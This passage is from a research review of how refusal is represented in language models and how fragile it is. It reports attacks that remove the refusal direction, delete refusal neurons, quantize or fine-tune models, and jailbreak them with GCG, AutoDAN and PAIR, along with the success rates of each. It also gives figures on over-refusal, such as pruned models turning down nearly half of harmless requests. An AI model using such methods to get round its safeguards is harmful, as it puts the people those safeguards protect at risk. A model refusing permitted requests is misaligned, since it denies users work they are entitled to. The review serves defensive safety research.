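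In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for safe behaviour in the weights instead. They traced it to less than 3% of the weights, according to a summary in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), cited in *Minionese* (2026), later found that many different directions can control refusal, not just one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of overly vague requests, and finds a distinct direction for each. But steering a model along any of these directions produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so the eleven kinds seem to share a common core.

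Refusal may still need a lot of capacity despite these small numbers. The direction represents the model's decision about a request, and the rest of the network may do a great deal of computation to reach that decision. In Nakkiran's second task, a robust classifier needs an enormous network to compute a one-bit label. The 3% figure may also understate the capacity needed, because it counts only the weights that are essential to refusal, and those may depend on many others that also serve ordinary tasks.

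*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it. In those cases, the failure isn't due to a lack of capacity to detect harm. The link between detecting harm and refusing has failed, and better training might strengthen that link without adding weights.

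### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues studied the opposite of refusal, which is writing a harmful answer. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of three chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. They set the weights that contributed most to zero, except those that ordinary tasks also needed. Zeroing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model, made the models' replies far less harmful under several kinds of jailbreak.

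Different kinds of harmful output depend on some of the same weights. When Orgad and colleagues used malware requests to identify weights and then removed them, the models also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, so they had lost a step in producing the answer but kept the knowledge behind it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of the harmful behaviour.

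Safety training seems to make this mechanism more compact. Before such training, suppressing harmful answers reduced the models' general ability much more than it did afterwards. In OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the separation between harmful answers and general ability grew gradually. It extended beyond refusal only once the developers trained the model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. Orgad and colleagues call this change "mechanistic compression", but admit they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general.

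The separation was also stronger in larger models. Small networks may have too little capacity to represent unrelated features separately, so the features overlap (superposition). Better safety training of the larger models could also explain the difference.

Removing the weights lowered the models' scores most on instruction-following tests, partly because the models refused too often. They also turned down more harmless requests for financial advice. But over-refusal doesn't explain the whole result, because when Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text.

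### Why cheap refusal may be fragile

If ordinary refusal depends on few weights, a small model should have room for it. But anything that disturbs those weights, such as an attacker's edits, pruning, or rounding errors, could then disable refusal. Refusal doesn't seem to be this concentrated in every model. When Elluru and colleagues pruned the components of a vision-language model that appeared most responsible for refusal, they did no more damage than by pruning random ones.

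Spreading refusal across several components might help it survive compression. If one component supplies the whole margin of a refusal, and compression adds an error with a typical size of half that margin, the refusal would flip 2.3% of the time. If four components each supply a quarter of the margin, with independent errors typically half the size of their contributions, the total error would be half as large and the refusal would flip only about 3 times in 100,000.

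However, four components take up more of the network than one, so robust refusal could need extra capacity even if ordinary refusal needs very little. If it does, spreading refusal through a network of fixed size should reduce the network's other abilities or make it refuse more harmless requests, and these effects should be larger in small models.

### Varied openings

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes part of the concentration to how refusals begin. When a model learns to refuse, training pushes its activations towards the vector for the first token of the refusal. Most refusals in the training data start with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", so these pushes point in nearly the same direction.

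To measure this, Labunets uses the stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. For a matrix M with one vector in each row, it is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

Stable rank is the total squared size of all the vectors divided by the largest share of that total along any one direction. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, it equals 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token. With 80 refusals, it is 1 if they all start with "I" and 16 if 16 different tokens each start five of them. Labunets found stable ranks of only about 1 to 3 in the activations of OLMo 2 1B on harmful requests.

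Labunets then trained copies of this model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it had previously answered. The questions were the same for every copy, but the number of distinct openings in the refusals ranged from one to 16. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. Copies trained on more openings spread refusal over more directions, and their refusal rate fell less when Labunets removed the main direction.

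A model with a billion parameters can therefore hold a less concentrated kind of refusal, but the trade-offs remain unclear. The questions were harmless, and the main experiments don't measure general ability. An attacker could also remove several directions at once, which Labunets doesn't address. Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence on their own.

### Training without the most important neurons

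Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, train a model to refuse without the neurons on which its refusals most depend. They identify these neurons, then switch them off a few at a time while continuing to train the model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. By the end, all of these neurons are off, so any remaining refusals must come from the rest of the network. They then switch the neurons back on, and the finished model has the same number of weights as before.

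The training data consisted of 1,000 pairs of replies, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The table shows results before and after this training. Harm scores run from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer). Disguised requests are harmful requests rewritten in ten ways, such as adding a role-play or an appeal to authority.

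| Model | Harm score, refusal neurons removed | Harm score, refusal direction removed | Complied with disguised requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |

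All four models had the capacity for much more robust refusal than their developers had given them. The smallest, Gemma, ended up complying with the fewest disguised requests. Llama-3.2-3B still complied with a third of them, but its size is unlikely to be the reason, since the smaller Gemma did far better.

All four models gained 9 to 14 points on a test of truthfulness. On the other four tests, the average change was −1.4 points for Gemma-2-2B, −0.9 for Llama-3.2-3B, −0.3 for Qwen3-4B and +0.3 for Llama-3-8B. These changes are small, but they are less favourable for smaller models, as we would expect if capacity were short. This pattern could easily be chance, because there were only four models from three developers and scores on individual tests changed by as much as 3.7 points.

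Over-refusal hardly changed, but the test was fairly easy because its 100 harmless prompts came from the same collection as the 150 in the training data. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened with a method called Deep Refusal. It complied with 21.8% of disguised requests but refused 48% of the harmless ones. The two networks were the same size and similarly robust, so limited capacity can't have made the much higher rate of over-refusal unavoidable.

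To check whether switching off neurons during training mattered, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gave Gemma the same training with every neuron left on. After neurons were deleted in an attack, the harm score was 0.52, compared with 0.23 for the full method. Switching off random neurons during training gave 0.50. These controls cover only attacks that delete neurons, so the better results on disguised requests may come partly from the extra safety training, whether or not it spread refusal through the network.

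### Training for tolerance to noise

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, aim at random damage rather than deliberate removal. They want a model whose safety error stays low when its weights change slightly, and they measure the problem by

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[f(\theta + \rho v)\big] - f(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights, f for the error on safety examples, v for random noise and ρ for its strength. A large value means that noise does a lot of harm. Ordinary training uses the gradient of f at the current weights, which gives no direct information about this quantity. Liu and colleagues therefore finish with a few steps of another method. They evaluate the error at two noisy copies of the model and move the weights towards the better one:

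$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Here β sets the distance between the copies, and the update subtracts a multiple of g from the weights. The method applies these steps only to the layers where noise and rounding weaken safety most.

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B complied with harmful requests, according to one of their three measures.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Unchanged | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations | Strong weight noise |
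|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% | 16.7% |
| After 100 ordinary steps of safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| After the noise-based steps as well | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 10.7% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. It reduced the damage caused by 4-bit weights from 10.3 percentage points to 2.3, although it never exposed the model to rounding. This fits the idea that rounding mainly flips refusals with narrow margins, because more safety training should widen those margins. The noise-based steps gave a further improvement of up to 2.4 points on this measure and up to 7.3 on another. In a separate comparison, ten noise-based steps did better than ten more steps of ordinary training.

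The average score on eleven ability tests fell from 67.8% to 66.5% during ordinary safety training, and the noise-based steps did not lower it further. Liu and colleagues don't report over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. They tested harmful requests under random damage but did not test jailbreaks.

### Restoring the refusal direction after pruning

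If refusal can be restored without adding weights or bits, that is evidence against the claim about representation, but only for the kinds of prompts tested, and only if the repaired model still answers harmless requests.

Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested. This direction was almost identical to the original model's in the quantized models, but it had shifted in the pruned ones, where its cosine similarity to the original was 0.34 to 0.90. To repair a pruned model, they slightly strengthen one layer's output along the original model's refusal direction. Finding that direction requires only 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts, and the repair needs no retraining.

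They report relative changes in attack success. For a half-pruned Llama-2-7B, attack success with an added string fell by 41%. That would take it from 24% to about 14%, compared with 9% before pruning. Success on plain requests fell by 17%. The model's scores on five ability tests changed by at most one point.

Some of the other figures are inconsistent. One pruned Llama-3-8B complied with 1 of 100 plain requests before the repair, and a count of one can't fall by the reported 18.4%. Chhabra and Khalili also don't report how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, which matters because Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse such requests.

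The repaired model is also slightly larger than the pruned one, because changing the layer's output fills in weights that pruning had set to zero. In Llama-2-7B, this could add about 1% to the number of remaining weights. Such a small addition is unlikely to supply much missing capacity, so the partial recovery suggests that pruning had left most of the mechanism in place.

### Safety patches and safer rounding

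*Q-resafe* repairs the safety of models after quantization. It uses the original model to help build pairs of preferred and rejected replies, then trains the quantized copy on them. To protect the copy's other abilities, it changes only the weights that matter most for safety. The paper reports that the repaired copies are about as safe as the originals, with little loss of usefulness.

The measurements taken before the repair already give reason to doubt that a shortage of bits explains the loss of refusal. Before quantization, Llama-2-7B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The table shows its compliance rate after three quantization methods that include some fine-tuning, here on ten harmless examples.

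| Method | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 17.1% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 15.1% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 41.7% |

Doubling the precision from 4 to 8 bits hardly helped. If low precision had caused refusal to fail, the 8-bit copies should have been much safer. The fine-tuning is a more likely cause, especially since replacing the ten harmless examples with ten harmful ones raised the 4-bit rates to between 71% and 85%.

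One can also try to prevent the damage while quantizing. Most methods choose the rounding that best reproduces the original model's outputs. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim, which is to keep the copy away from the base model that existed before chat and safety training. In simplified form, they minimise

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, p_{\text{copy}}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{copy}})$$

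where p stands for each model's probabilities for the next token, KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and α is 0.75. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models disagree most, since that is where safety training probably had the largest effect.

The method needs only 128 samples of ordinary text and no safety data. The table compares it with OSTQuant, the strongest of the other methods Wee and colleagues tested. Both use 4 bits for weights and activations. Each cell shows the score on SafetyBench, a test of safety questions, and then the average score on eleven ability tests.

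| Model | Original | OSTQuant | Wee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 / 68.0 | 57.5 / 65.3 | 60.1 / 65.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 / 62.3 | 48.9 / 60.2 | 49.7 / 59.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 / 68.7 | 66.5 / 67.0 | 66.8 / 66.4 |

With the same number of bits, the Llama models recovered at least half of the SafetyBench score they had lost under OSTQuant, while Qwen recovered about a tenth. Llama-2 and Qwen lost roughly a point of ability in the process. SafetyBench measures whether a model correctly answers questions about safety. A model can do well on it and still comply with a harmful request, so these results are weak evidence about refusal.

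A different approach is to give refusal more bits. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes hybrid formats that preserve the neurons most important for safety. Such formats could add little to the model's size. Keeping 3% of the weights at 16 bits in a model that otherwise uses 4.5 would add only about a third of a bit per weight on average. If this restored refusal, the result would still be harder to interpret than a repair at equal size, because the model would have gained some capacity as well as better-placed precision.

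### Removing weights tied to unsafe output

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* makes models safer by removing weights. The method collects a model's own safe and unsafe replies and identifies weights that are more active in the unsafe ones. It then removes these weights gradually, without retraining, until the model has lost about 3% of its weights. The table shows results before and after pruning for three Mistral models and an 8-bit copy of the smallest. The last column is a conversation score out of 10.

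| Model | Unsafe replies | Refused harmless requests | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| 7 billion, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| 12 billion | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| 23 billion | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Every model became much safer with fewer weights, so a lack of capacity to refuse didn't cause the unsafe replies. But over-refusal roughly doubled in the 7-billion-parameter models and rose by about 8 points in the larger ones.

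A small network might have less capacity to separate harmful from harmless requests, which would explain the difference. However, the three models also differ in age and training, and the conversation score fell about as much in the larger models as in the small one. The results also depended heavily on which weights were pruned. After a single uniform pass that pruned 3% of the weights, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave unsafe replies 11.2% of the time, and its conversation score fell sharply to 2.70.

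The pruned 7-billion-parameter model also resisted jailbreaks better. The attack success rate fell from 53.2% to 17.5% for GCG, from 45.7% to 0.7% for AutoDAN, and from 54.0% to 21.8% for PAIR. Part of this improvement presumably has the same cause as the over-refusal, since a model that refuses nearly half the harmless requests in a test will also refuse many jailbreaks.

### Attacks on the repaired model

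A repair that hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, may only have moved the weakness somewhere the old attacks don't reach. Chhabra and Khalili, for example, used attack strings prepared in advance, because generating new ones takes a lot of computation. A string that no longer works on a repaired model may need only small changes to work again.

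The attacks on the pruned Mistral model were more flexible. PAIR, which adjusts its prompts to the target's replies, was the most successful attack after pruning. Orgad and colleagues cite Schwinn and Geisler (2024) and Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that defences meant to harden models beyond ordinary safety training were not robust.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested a simple adaptive attack, in which the attacker removes three times as many neurons. The harm score for their hardened Llama-3-8B more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.25, while Gemma-2-2B's rose only from 0.23 to 0.27. All four hardened models still scored well below their unprotected versions. But deleting up to 15% of a model's neurons may also leave it unable to write a useful harmful answer, which would lower the score even if the model didn't refuse.
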